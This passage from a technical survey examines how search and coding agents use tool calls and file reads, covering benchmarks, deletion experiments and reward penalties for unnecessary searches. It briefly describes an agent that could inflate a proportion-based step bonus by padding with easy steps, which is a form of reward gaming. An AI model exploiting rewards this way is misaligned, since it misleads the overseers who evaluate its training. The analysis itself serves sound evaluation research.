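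When He and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on long search trajectories, the number of calls on HotpotQA roughly tripled, but accuracy fell. The 3-billion-parameter model went from 4.31 to 12.40 calls and lost 3.5 percentage points, while the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.95 to 9.23 calls and lost 5.9 points. Only the 14-billion-parameter model became more accurate, and it later kept that improvement with far fewer calls.

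Comparing attempts by a single checkpoint doesn't solve the problem, because difficult questions lead to both more searching and more errors. In this invented example, searching more helps on both easy and hard questions:

| Questions | Correct after few searches | Correct after many searches |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Hard | 4 of 20 (20%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All | 76 of 100 (76%) | 51 of 100 (51%) |

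Searching looks harmful in the combined figures because most of the long attempts were on hard questions. Mehtiyev and Assunção's coding data showed a similar reversal. Comparing attempts at the same question removes the differences in difficulty, but an agent may still search longer in attempts that started badly. The safest way to test the effect of searching is therefore to vary the amount deliberately.

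Tang, Xiang and colleagues let a model search for longer without any training. They ran gpt-oss-120b on BrowseComp with a context of 32,000 tokens, which usually fills up after 10 to 15 turns, and it scored 9.0%. When the harness removed old tool results, the same model could continue for nearly 100 turns and scored 33.3%. Keeping all the text and expanding the context to 128,000 tokens also raised the score, to 30.3%, so most of the gain probably came from having room to keep searching rather than from removing distracting text.

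They also varied the trained DeepMiner agent's limit on tool calls. Its BrowseComp score rose steadily, passing 30% at about 60 calls and reaching 33.5% at 100, so the last 40 calls added about 3.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that long searches help on these questions, though each additional call adds little by that stage. The test may overstate the benefit of the last 40 calls, because an agent that knew it had only 60 might have planned better.

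The budget test doesn't show how much of DeepMiner's improvement during training came from searching longer. To find out, an evaluator could run the fine-tuned and reinforcement-trained checkpoints on the same questions with limits of 10, 20, 40, 60 and 100 calls, telling each agent its limit. If the reinforcement-trained checkpoint led by about 12 points at every limit, better use of each call would explain the gain. If the two were level at 20 calls and the reinforcement-trained checkpoint led only at 60 or 100, the gain would come mainly from its ability to use a longer search.

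## Working out which files a coding task required

Changing an agent's budget shows how much its searching helps overall, but not which files or pages were useful. For coding tasks, an evaluator can compare what the agent read with a gold context, the set of files or lines that experts judged necessary and sufficient for the fix. The evaluator can also delete some of what the agent read and see whether it still succeeds. Both methods can misjudge a file that was worth opening but turned out to be irrelevant.

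### How experts build a gold context

In *ContextBench*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prepared gold contexts for 1,136 tasks from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. They pooled tasks from four existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, and removed duplicates. They then favoured tasks that few agents had solved and those whose accepted fixes changed many files or widely separated parts of a project.

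An annotator starts from the accepted patch, the code change that fixed the problem. From each edited location, the annotator traces the functions and classes the code uses, the classes it inherits from, and the path data takes through it. The annotator aims to record everything needed to write the fix and nothing redundant. This takes an expert about 40 minutes per task.

GPT-5 then writes five patches using only the selected code, and the selection counts as sufficient if at least one patch passes the official tests. A second annotator removes any code the fix doesn't need, and the two annotators agree on a final version. If all five patches fail, two more annotators repeat the process in turn, and all three agree on a version. A task can enter the benchmark even if no patch passes, because the researchers also accept a selection on which the annotators closely agree.

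One success in five is a lenient standard. GPT-5 might also reproduce the fix for a well-known public bug from its training data, so a patch could pass even if the selection lacked something essential. Giving GPT-5 each bug report without any code would show how often this happens.

### Scoring what the agent read

The two main scores compare the code an agent retrieved with the gold context:

context recall = gold context the agent retrieved / all the gold context

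context precision = gold context the agent retrieved / everything the agent retrieved

Li and colleagues calculate both measures for files, blocks (such as functions and classes) and lines. The choice matters because an agent that opens a whole 500-line file to find 25 relevant lines has a precision of 1 by file but only 0.05 by line. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026), a benchmark for finding relevant files, reports that the evidence for a task took up a similar share of the file that contained it, with a median of 4.7%.

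Suppose a harder version of the table-export bug has a gold context of three files, and the agent opens seven files, one of them twice.

| Step | File opened | In the gold context? | Gold files seen so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `cli.py` | No | 0 |
| 2 | `export.py` | Yes | 1 |
| 3 | `config.py` | No | 1 |
| 4 | `table.py` | Yes | 2 |
| 5 | `format.py` | No | 2 |
| 6 | `cache.py` | No | 2 |
| 7 | `io/writer.py` | Yes | 3 |
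| 8 | `export.py` | Yes | 3 |

Before submitting its fix, the agent lists `export.py`, `io/writer.py` and `cli.py` as the files it used. Its scores depend on whether the evaluator counts every file the agent opened or only the ones it listed.

| Score, by file | Everything opened | Files listed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 3/3 = 1.00 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Precision | 3/7 = 0.43 | 2/3 = 0.67 |

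Three more measures describe the search itself. Redundancy is the share of each step's content that the agent had already seen, averaged over every step after the first. Only step 8 repeats anything, so redundancy is 1/7, or 0.14. Usage drop is the share of the gold context that the agent saw but left off its final list. Here it is 1/3, because the agent opened `table.py` but didn't list it. Efficiency is the average recall over the eight steps. Here it is 0.58, and it would have been higher if the agent had found the three gold files sooner.

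### Results for four models

Li and colleagues tested four models from 2025 on 500 of the tasks, using the simple harness mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | Line recall | Line precision | Redundancy | Usage drop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.606 | 0.301 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 47.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.588 | 0.374 | 0.708 | 0.196 | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.313 | 0.529 | 0.558 | 0.431 | 36.4% |
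| Devstral 2 | 0.404 | 0.485 | 0.672 | 0.435 | 40.2% |

According to the definitions in the paper's appendices, these columns measure different things. When an agent tries to submit its patch, the harness stops it and prompts it to list the lines of code it used. Recall and precision measure only that list. Redundancy covers everything the agent inspected, and usage drop compares that with the list.

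GPT-5's precision of 0.301 therefore means that about 70% of the lines it listed were outside the gold context. The published tables don't give precision for everything it read, so they don't show how much of its reading was wasted. By file, the list's precision was 0.709, so GPT-5 mostly named the right files but included many lines from them that the experts had left out. It also read in large pieces, averaging 119 lines per step over about six steps, whereas Devstral 2 took 22 steps of about 12 lines each.

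If usage drop refers to lines, it gives a rough estimate of how many of the gold lines each model saw. GPT-5 listed 60.6% of the gold lines after dropping 17.9% of those it had seen, so it would have seen about 0.606 / (1 − 0.179), or 74%. The same calculation gives 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which listed only 31%. Much of Gemini's low recall may therefore come from omitting lines it had seen. A model may also have used lines that it didn't list.

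Li and colleagues conclude that the models consistently favour recall over precision. In their line-level results, this is true of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 have higher precision than recall.

Their comparison of harnesses is also uneven because the instructions differ. Those for mini-SWE-agent ask for the code the agent used to create its patch, while those for SWE-agent ask for all the source files and lines it examined. With GPT-5 in both, file precision was 0.709 in mini-SWE-agent and 0.537 in SWE-agent, and the broader request could account for some of that gap. Low precision didn't prevent success, since GPT-5 solved the most tasks, 51.2%, in a harness called Prometheus, where its line precision was only 0.195.

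### Useful files outside the gold context

Annotators start from one accepted patch, but an equally good patch might require different code. Li and colleagues checked this on 82 tasks that had two or three equivalent patches, tracing a separate gold context from each patch. The average overlap was 0.95, measured as the amount of code two contexts share divided by the amount that appears in either. Two 100-line contexts would need to share 97 or 98 lines to overlap that much.

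This is good evidence that the gold context depends little on which of several equivalent patches the annotator starts from. But every patch in the test was already correct, so the test can't show what an agent had to read to find the fault. Suppose the agent in the example above thought there was a 30% chance that the cache was dropping the last row. Opening `cache.py` ruled that out and could have stopped the agent from editing the wrong file. The read had a positive value of information when the agent made it, although it lowers precision when scored by an evaluator who knows the answer.

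Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They describe the gold context as compact and sufficient, but don't claim that it is the smallest possible set. They also advise against using precision to strictly penalize agents for reading anything else that might help.

Labels based on relevance can still match people's judgements fairly well. In a sample checked for *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026), a rule for marking relevant files identified 561 of the 575 cases that people judged helpful, and people agreed with 94.4% of the cases it marked as helpful. But the paper warns that a file can help an agent reason without appearing in the final patch. Reviewers who already know where the fault was may also undervalue files that only helped the agent rule something out.

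Qin and Xie are more cautious about penalizing files outside the gold set. They define a gold file as one the agent needs to read next, and their 345 tasks with gold files include finding the tests for a code change and finding the cause of a reproduced failure. They verified the evidence for each label but didn't try to label every useful file, so they use the share of non-gold files only as a diagnostic. Otherwise, a helpful file that nobody had judged would count as waste. In the failure tasks, the visible test is supporting evidence rather than gold, although an agent might sensibly open it first.

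Agents can also read too few of the files a task requires. On 287 of these tasks, Qin and Xie found that the agents opened no gold files in 27% to 35% of cases. An evaluator who measured only excess reading would miss these failures.

In a small pilot with 45 tasks, an agent that started with the gold files made an average of 4.2 tool calls and read 1,736 further tokens. When it started with nothing, it made 3.7 calls and read 2,137 tokens. It may have kept looking because it didn't know that the gold files were enough. It also had to submit three files, although tasks of this kind average about 1.4 gold files, so it had a reason to look for more. The agent attempted each task only once in each condition.

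Precision also depends on what counts as retrieving a file. In the attempts examined in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026), the names of 50.5 different files appeared on average, but the agents visited only 6.5 of them. If there were three gold files and the agent visited all three, precision would be 0.46 counting only visited files and 0.06 counting every file named.

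### Deleting what the agent read

In deletion experiments, researchers remove text from an agent's context and compare the agent's success with and without it, so experts don't have to decide in advance which files matter. Researchers do this mainly to avoid processing old text again on every turn. *SWE-Pruner* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked in mini-SWE-agent, reading files and directories accounted for 76.1% of the tokens, running programs for 12.1% and edits for 11.8%. The proportions vary with the harness, since edits returned more than half the tokens in Kumar and Pandey's data.

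Wang, Shi and colleagues filter text before the agent sees it. When reading, the agent can include a question, such as how the program handles authentication, and a small model returns only the lines it scores as relevant. Without a question, the agent gets the full text.

Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2026) remove text after an agent has gathered it. In *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction*, they inspected 100 trajectories and found waste in nearly all of them. Some text was useless, such as lists of cache files, and some repeated earlier text. Other text was no longer needed, often because the agent had opened several files to find the faulty one. Their method, AgentDiet, uses a cheaper model to shorten long steps two steps after they occur. It cut input tokens by 39.9% to 59.7% across two models and two benchmarks, and success rates stayed within two percentage points of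 the original.

That result doesn't prove that the cheaper model identified waste correctly. In a preliminary test on 100 tasks, the unmodified agent solved 65%. It still solved 64% when Xiao and colleagues deleted a random 75% of the text in long, older steps, and 58% when they deleted all of that text. The average number of steps rose from 39.7 to 45.0 with the random deletion and to 45.4 with the full deletion, partly because the agent went back for information it had lost.

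Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) studied random deletion more systematically in *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*. They tried 42 settings on two agents, mini-SWE-agent and Trae Agent, using 100 tasks and 9,400 runs in total. Across the settings, they varied what they deleted, how much, and whether they deleted it immediately or after two turns.

| Study and agent | Text removed | When | Tasks solved | Average or median turns |
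|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Shi and colleagues, mini-SWE-agent | Lines a small model scores as irrelevant | Before the agent sees them | 70.6% → 72.0% | 51.0 → 41.7 |
| Xiao and colleagues, Trae Agent | Text a second model considers waste | After two steps | 64.5% → 66.5% | 39.6 → 40.0 |
| Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues, Trae Agent | All tool output | After two turns | 74.6% → 70% | 73% more |
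| Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues, Trae Agent | All tool output | Before the agent sees it | 74.6% → 0% | Reached the 200-turn limit |

The last two rows differ only in whether the agent had each tool result for two turns before losing it. The agent solved nearly as many tasks as usual with that delay and none without it. An agent may therefore have needed a piece of text at first, even if it can safely lose it later.

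An agent can often do without old text because it has already written down what it learned. For instance, after reading `cache.py`, it might note that the cache keeps every row, and then it needs only the note, not the file's contents. Results from Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues fit this explanation. Trae Agent solved 72 tasks when they deleted all its older reasoning and 70 when they deleted all its older tool output, but only 43 when they deleted both. Deleting both also removed the record of the agent's commands, so lost notes may not explain the whole drop.

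In 37 of the 42 tests with a delay, deletion caused no statistically significant loss of success. The smallest significant loss was about seven tasks out of 100, so these tests could have missed smaller ones. Agents also made up for lost text by fetching it again. When the researchers randomly deleted half of Trae Agent's tool results after two turns, it later repeated 27% of the deleted file reads but only 9% of those it still had. Because the deletions were random, the difference shows that the agent still had a use for some of the deleted results. Across the tests, agents reread deleted results 1.5 to 5 times as often as kept ones.

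If an agent rereads a file after it was deleted from the context, that shows only that the agent needed the file after the deletion. If the agent never rereads it, the file may have been useless, or the agent may already have got what it needed from it. Deletion experiments therefore help a developer decide what to keep in the context, but they can't show that the agent shouldn't have opened a file.

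Filtering out text before the agent sees it is a closer test of whether the agent needed that text. Wang, Shi and colleagues' results suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not need many of the lines it would normally receive, since it solved 360 tasks with filtering and 353 without. But agents can compensate for the missing text here too. When GLM-4.6 answered questions about three repositories, filtering made it take 29% to 41% more turns, and it tended to explore more files before answering. An evaluator could test one file directly by blocking access to it from the start and running the task many times. The agent would need to know the block was deliberate, or it might waste turns trying to explain the missing file.

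Some tasks may not require the agent to read any files. Mini-SWE-agent solved 14 of 100 tasks when Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues deleted all tool output before the model saw it. They suggest the model may have relied on the bug report or remembered the fix.

Deletion can also change how often an agent needs to reread files. *CORVUS* (Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) found that 26% of Claude Sonnet 4's file reads were repeats (834 of 3,207). Agents reread files to check their edits, because the files have changed, or because the text is far back in the context. Its system keeps one current copy of each relevant file in the prompt instead of adding another at every read. This cut repeat reads by up to 86% with similar success rates, so a high redundancy score may reflect how the harness stores files more than how the agent chooses them.

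### Why average file counts can't settle the question

Du and colleagues' trained agent examined an average of 6.92 files before its first edit, and *ContextBench* averages four gold files per task. The difference of about three files doesn't measure how many files the agent read unnecessarily, because the two averages come from different tasks and count different things.

Li and colleagues chose tasks with widely spread edits and excluded those that needed little context. Their average varies by language, from 3.0 gold files for Python to 6.5 for Go. Du and colleagues' count comes from their own training tasks and stops at the first edit, whereas the gold context covers everything needed for the complete fix. An agent might open some required files only after editing the first one.

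Even on the same tasks, equal averages wouldn't show that an agent had read the right files. On a task with four gold files, it could open four files that weren't gold. Comparing averages would also imply that Du and colleagues' untrained agent, which examined 3.45 files, read about half a file too few. Either conclusion would require comparing the files the agent opened with the gold files for the same task.

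### Comparing checkpoints on the same tasks

No published study appears to have measured a full coding agent's context recall and precision at successive reinforcement-learning checkpoints. The closest work trains separate models to find code. *CodeScout* (2026) rewards a model for the accuracy of the locations it submits, and *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) compares rewards that give different weight to recall. Both score the model's final answer, not what it read to get there. Precision in *A^2Agent* (2026) also counts only submitted locations, so an agent that opened forty files and submitted the three correct ones would have a precision of 1.

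An evaluator could make a better comparison with existing tools. They could take the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, several saved during training and the final one, then run each several times on the same *ContextBench* tasks. The software in EuniAI's *ContextBench* repository takes trajectory files and compares the code an agent viewed with the gold context. The evaluator should first check that the software recognises every way these agents read files, because Du and colleagues' agent moved from shell commands to a viewing tool.

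The tasks must not appear in the training data, and the agent should know as little as possible about the projects. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) disguised repositories by changing how they looked without changing what the code did. Success fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points on the disguised versions, and 81.6% to 83.6% of the agents' extra actions went to exploring and locating code. An agent that recognises a project can therefore skip much of the reading. Running each checkpoint on both the original and disguised versions would help show whether a change in reading came from familiarity with the project.

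The evaluator should score everything the agent inspected before its first edit, then score the whole attempt separately. Asking the agent to list the files it used could change how it works, so it would be better not to ask. Suppose a task has four gold files. The early checkpoint opens four files, two of them gold, so its recall and precision are both 0.50. The later checkpoint opens the same four files plus four more.

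| Gold files the later checkpoint finds | Recall | Precision | Gold files among the four added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

If the later checkpoint finds all four gold files, it has doubled its reading with no loss of precision. If it finds no new ones, none of the added files were ones the experts considered necessary. If it finds only one more, the result is harder to judge, because precision has fallen but that file might have made the fix possible. The evaluator should therefore report how many of the added files were gold, along with the success rate.

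A second control would test whether the later checkpoint chooses files better or only reads more of them. The evaluator could tell the early checkpoint to open eight files before editing. If it also finds three gold files, the later checkpoint has probably learned to read more files without choosing them better. If the early checkpoint still finds only two, the later one is choosing its additional files better.

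People would then need to review a sample of the non-gold files. For each file, a reviewer could read the log up to just before the agent opened it, without knowing the checkpoint, the accepted patch or the outcome. The reviewer would judge whether the file had a reasonable chance of changing what the agent did next. Opening `cache.py` to check a plausible suspicion would count as useful, but opening a licence file during the same bug fix would not.

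## Detecting and reducing unnecessary searches

Few research questions come with a gold context, but an evaluator can find out whether an agent needed to search by switching the search tool off. If the agent still answers correctly, its searches were unnecessary. If it fails without search but could have answered after two searches, any searches after the second were redundant. An agent can have either fault without the other, so an evaluator should measure them separately.

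### Running a question with and without search

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) used a procedure that can detect both faults. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, cut the record off after each search, and had the model answer using only the results up to that point. They counted the smallest number of searches that still gave a correct answer as the number needed. In this invented example, an agent made five searches on each of two questions.

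| Results the agent may use | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| None | Correct | Wrong |
| First search | Correct | Wrong |
| First two searches | Correct | Correct |
| First three, four or five searches | Correct | Correct |

The agent needed none of its five searches on question A and only two of its five on question B. Across six models, Xie and colleagues counted an average of 0.620 searches per question where 0.364 would have been enough, an excess of about 70%.

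A correct response can also be a lucky guess. The question about Turing's and Shannon's universities has only two possible answers, so an agent that guesses will be right half the time. In their training method SAAS, Tang and colleagues run four attempts at each question without search and class it as answerable from memory if at least two succeed. An agent guessing between two options would pass that test 69% of the time. Requiring at least seven correct answers out of eight would reduce this to under 4%.

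The attempts used to sort questions should not also be used to measure accuracy. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) gave models mathematics problems without tools and called a problem simple if at least four of eight attempts succeeded. When they allowed the models to run Python code, the average accuracy of six open-weight models on their simple problems fell from 95.8% to 81.3%. Some of that fall would probably have occurred even if the tool made no difference, because selecting problems with good results also selects some lucky runs. A new set of attempts without tools would show how much.

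### Searching by default under an outcome-only reward

When Tang and colleagues trained an agent by rewarding only correct answers, by step 50 it was searching in almost every attempt. Redundant searches became more common throughout training and eventually made up about half of all searches.

The 50% figure is hard to interpret because Tang and colleagues define a redundant search as one made after the agent has found sufficient evidence, but don't explain how they judged sufficiency during training. In their final tests, they used a rule from *HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The model answers the search query from memory, and the search counts as redundant if that answer agrees with the retrieved documents. By this rule, only 15.4% of the searches by an outcome-trained agent with 7 billion parameters were redundant.

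These two figures don't conflict, because the second rule detects searches for facts the model already knew. It would miss a third search for a fact the agent had looked up twice but couldn't have recalled on its own. In the terms used here, it detects unnecessary searches on parts of a question.

The final tests also confirmed that outcome-trained agents search by default. Agents of three sizes searched on every question they could have answered without searching. An agent fine-tuned on successful attempts, with no reinforcement learning, searched on 52.5% of such questions. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of reinforcement learning, since some of the fine-tuning examples showed the agent answering without a search. The change within the outcome-only run is better evidence because that run began from one model and used one reward throughout.

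Other studies have found similar growth. Search-R1, a 2025 training method that mainly rewards correct answers, is the usual baseline in this research. *AutoSearch* (Sun, Chong and colleagues, 2026) includes training curves in which the number of searches under Search-R1 stayed low at first and rose substantially later. When Zeng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with Python, the number of turns in which it called a tool rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem.

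Published search counts for Search-R1 vary widely. For models with 3 billion parameters, Wu and colleagues report 2.45 searches per question, Tang and colleagues report 1.47, and Sun and colleagues report 1.52 or 1.91, depending on the version. SAAS averaged 1.13 at this size, which is 54% below the highest of these counts but only 23% below the lowest. An evaluator should therefore rerun the baseline under the same conditions before accepting a claimed reduction.

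### Questions that no search can answer

Searching cannot answer some questions. OverSearchQA, a benchmark by Xie and colleagues, has 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of these ask about the future, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup. Others rest on a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay, or omit something essential, such as which Georgia the user means when asking for its capital. The answerable questions are similar in length and subject. When a question is unanswerable, the model should abstain, for example by saying that nobody knows or by asking for the missing detail.

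Xie and colleagues ran nine models on the benchmark with and without a search tool, allowing up to ten searches per question.

| Average over nine models | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions answered correctly | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Unanswerable questions on which the model abstained | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| Cost per correct response, in tokens | 382 | 765 |

Much of the drop in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models lost about 2.5 percentage points on average, though Kimi-K2 improved slightly.

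Search results may encourage a model to answer because they seldom state that a question has no answer. Only 13% to 22% of the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions said so. Models abstained about 90% of the time or more when they retrieved only these documents, but less than 20% of the time when every relevant document seemed to support an answer. This comparison doesn't prove that the documents caused the abstentions, because searches on obviously unanswerable questions may return more of them. Adding such documents to the collection raised abstention by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search tool rarely ranked them highly.

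The cost in the table's last row is a measure that Xie and colleagues call Tokens Per Correctness:

cost of a response = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches

Tokens Per Correctness = total cost of all responses / number of correct responses

A correct abstention counts as a correct response. Xie and colleagues say they based the weights on typical prices, including $0.60 per million tokens written and $5 per thousand searches. At those prices, one search costs as much as about 8,300 written tokens rather than the 500 the measure assumes, so the measure greatly understates the cost of searching. Evaluators should base the weights on the prices they pay.

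A rise in this measure doesn't always indicate waste. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's limit on search turns from zero to one, and the tokens used per correct response rose from 722 to 3,527, but that first search also brought the largest gain in accuracy. Raising the limit from three turns to nineteen nearly doubled the tokens per correct response, from 4,661 to 9,120, while overall accuracy slipped from 60.85% to 60.05%. The later increase looks wasteful, which one can tell only by checking accuracy as well.

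None of these results isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues conclude that reasoning models over-search more than other models, but they compare GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini and a deep-research version of o4-mini, which differ in many ways besides their use of reinforcement learning. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled its cost per correct response, but reasoning effort is a setting on an already trained model, and the cost measure counts reasoning tokens as well as searches. When they truncated the search records, they found that o4-mini had made about half as many searches per question as GPT-4o-mini (0.41 against 0.83), and a smaller percentage of them were excessive.

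### Why a fixed penalty failed

An obvious way to discourage needless searches is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every search. When Tang and colleagues tried this, the number of searches fell sharply, but accuracy was lower than with an outcome-only reward, and training collapsed around step 250. They conclude that the agent had learned to avoid searches it needed.

A fixed penalty deducts as much for a search that finds a missing fact as for one that confirms what the model knows. Dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO can make the problem worse. Suppose four attempts at a hard question make zero, one, two and three searches, and all answer wrongly. An outcome-only reward would give them all zero advantage. With a penalty of 0.05 per search, the rewards become 0, −0.05, −0.10 and −0.15, and the advantages become 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The update then strongly favours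 the attempt that didn't search, on a question where the agent probably needed to search better. Tang and colleagues don't specify whether their fixed penalty applied to wrong answers, but any penalty that applies to them will have this effect.

The agent's need to search also changed during training. The share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. Labels assigned at step 100 would therefore have been wrong for at least 11.6% of questions by step 300. A penalty that suited the agent at one stage might be too harsh or too lenient at another.

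*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that prompts discouraging tool use reduced calls on easy tasks and also on hard ones, where the models needed them.

Even so, Zeng and colleagues reduced tool calls with a fixed penalty. They continued training models that had already learned to use Python through reinforcement learning, and penalized only correct answers, by 0.05 per call. Across three mathematics benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 1.7 tool-call turns, compared with 5.1 for the version trained only for correct answers. Its average accuracy was 1.1 points lower.

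This penalty began after the model had learned to use the tool, and it never favoured a quick wrong answer over a slower one. Either difference could explain why it succeeded where the other penalty failed. The task may also matter, since a model can solve many mathematics problems without running code but cannot deduce an obscure fact it never learned.

### Adjusting the penalty to each question

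SAAS also starts its penalty late and applies it only to correct answers, but varies the penalty by question. At each training step, the current model makes eight attempts at a question, four with search disabled and four with it enabled. The results put the question in one of three classes, and the class determines the penalty. The last column shows the reward for a correct answer after five searches, the SAAS maximum, when two would have been enough.

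| Class | Results of the eight attempts | Penalty | Reward after five searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search needed | At least two correct without search | 0.05 for every search | 0.75 |
| Search needed | None correct without search, at least one correct with it | 0.05 for every search above the minimum | 0.85 |
| Undetermined | Anything else | None | 1.00 |

The minimum sufficient count is the smallest number of searches in any correct attempt with search enabled. For a question that needs searching, the penalty is:

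penalty = 0.05 × max(0, searches made − minimum sufficient count) = 0.05 × (5 − 2) = 0.15

An attempt that makes two searches and answers correctly keeps the full reward of 1. A partly correct answer gets partial credit for the words it got right, with no search penalty. SAAS calculates advantages separately for attempts with and without search, because the weaker results without search could otherwise make every attempt with search look good.

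Training has two stages. The first rewards the agent only for the quality of its answers, which gives it time to learn how to search. The second adds the penalties, and begins when the agent's accuracy on held-out questions stops improving. In the 3-billion-parameter run, searches rose to about two per question in the first stage and fell below one in the second, with only a small, temporary drop in answer quality.

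Tang and colleagues tested what each part of the method contributed at this size.

| Version | Accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only reward | 46.5% | 2.26 |
| Full SAAS | 45.8% | 1.13 |
| Question classes fixed before training | 42.8% | 1.07 |
| Penalties from the start | 40.9% | 0.95 |

Starting the penalties immediately saved less than a fifth of a search per question and lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Cognition had a similar problem when it trained SWE-Check for speed from the start. Fixing the classes before training also lowered accuracy, as one would expect if the agent's knowledge changes during training.

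These differences may partly reflect chance variation between training runs. When Tang and colleagues raised the threshold for "no search needed" from two correct attempts to three, accuracy fell from 45.8% to 43.7%. They attribute the fall to less stable estimates. But the higher threshold should have allowed more searching by exempting some questions from penalties, and the number of searches barely changed. Some of the two-point drop may therefore be noise.

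### How one lucky guess lowers the minimum

The minimum sufficient count depends on a single attempt, so one lucky guess can set it too low. Suppose a question requires two facts, each of which takes one search to find. One attempt finds the first fact and guesses the second correctly. Two others make both searches, and a fourth makes five searches. All four answers are correct. The guess lowers the minimum from two to one, which changes the advantages as follows.

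| Attempt | Searches | Advantage with a minimum of 2 | Advantage with a minimum of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses the second fact | 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Finds both facts | 2 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Finds both facts | 2 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Keeps searching | 5 | −1.73 | −1.67 |

The guess earns the same credit as the two attempts that found both facts when the minimum is correct, but three times as much when the lower minimum is used. An attempt that guesses correctly without searching would lower the minimum to zero. Every search would then incur a penalty, even though SAAS had classed the question as one that needs searching.

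Extra attempts make such an error more likely. If each attempt has a 10% chance of a lucky guess, the chance of at least one lucky guess is 34% with four attempts and 57% with eight.

The accuracy reward limits the damage, because most guesses fail. An agent that guesses correctly one time in ten gives up far more reward than the 0.05 it saves by skipping a search. The distortion matters most when a second search would raise accuracy by only a few points, since skipping it then loses little accuracy reward.

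Sun and colleagues' method, AutoSearch, instead finds the minimum number of searches within each attempt. The agent writes a provisional answer after every search. Searches count as useful until this answer first matches the correct one, and AutoSearch penalizes each later search by 0.1. A lucky guess can still set that cutoff too early, but only for that attempt. Asking for several provisional answers from the same evidence would catch more lucky guesses but require more computation.

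Removing only AutoSearch's efficiency reward raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average from 1.36 to 3.28 searches per question. Accuracy fell from 44.3% to 43.3%, so the extra searches brought no overall benefit.

### HiPRAG's bonus for good steps

HiPRAG judges each step of an attempt rather than the total number of searches. Wu and colleagues require the agent to write its work as separate, labelled steps. For every step with a search, the model answers the query again from memory, and a second language model compares this answer with the step's conclusion. If they match, HiPRAG counts the search as unnecessary. For every step without a search, another language model checks the facts and logic, and any error counts as a failure to search when the agent should have.

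The agent receives a bonus for good steps only if its final answer and its format are both correct. In that case, the reward is:

reward = 1 + 0.4 × good steps / all steps

An agent that makes five searches, three of them for facts it already knew, has two good steps out of five and earns 1.16. If it had made only the two necessary searches, it would have earned 1.40. A wrong answer in the correct format earns 0.2 no matter how few searches the agent made, so guessing quickly brings no bonus.

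An agent could also raise the bonus without cutting any searches, because the bonus depends on a proportion. Adding five correct steps from memory to the first attempt would make seven of its ten steps good and increase its reward to 1.28. The test also can't detect repeated searches for a fact the model doesn't know. It may penalise a sensible check, because a model that is right about a fact only 60% of the time will often match the search result when it answers from memory.

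In the *HiPRAG* paper, Wu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with and without the bonus. The rate of unnecessary searches was 2.3% with the bonus and 5.2% without it, and accuracy was 67.2% and 61.2%, respectively. The larger drop highlighted in the paper's summary, from over 27% to 2.3%, uses agents from earlier work for the higher figure.

Most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from discouraging missed searches. In tests with a 3-billion-parameter model, Wu and colleagues applied the two checks separately.

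| Steps the bonus evaluates | Accuracy | Unnecessary searches | Steps without search that contain errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| Searches only | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| Steps without search only | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
| Both | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

Rewarding the agent only for avoiding unnecessary searches led it to rely more on faulty memory. An evaluator who tracked only the share of unnecessary searches would have counted this as an improvement.

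### Where restraint lowered accuracy

On seven sets of questions, Tang and colleagues compared SAAS with their own runs of HiPRAG and the outcome-only reward. These are the results for models with 7 billion parameters, with searches per question in brackets.

| Questions | Outcome-only | SAAS | HiPRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73.9% (2.26) | 74.0% (0.56) | 74.0% (2.04) |
| PopQA | 48.0% (2.40) | 47.4% (1.01) | 46.8% (2.03) |
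| Natural Questions | 48.3% (2.32) | 47.8% (0.74) | 56.0% (1.96) |
| HotpotQA | 57.6% (3.02) | 53.6% (0.96) | 57.3% (2.16) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 49.2% (3.86) | 45.9% (1.18) | 43.5% (2.39) |
| MuSiQue | 25.3% (3.63) | 22.6% (1.30) | 23.8% (2.55) |
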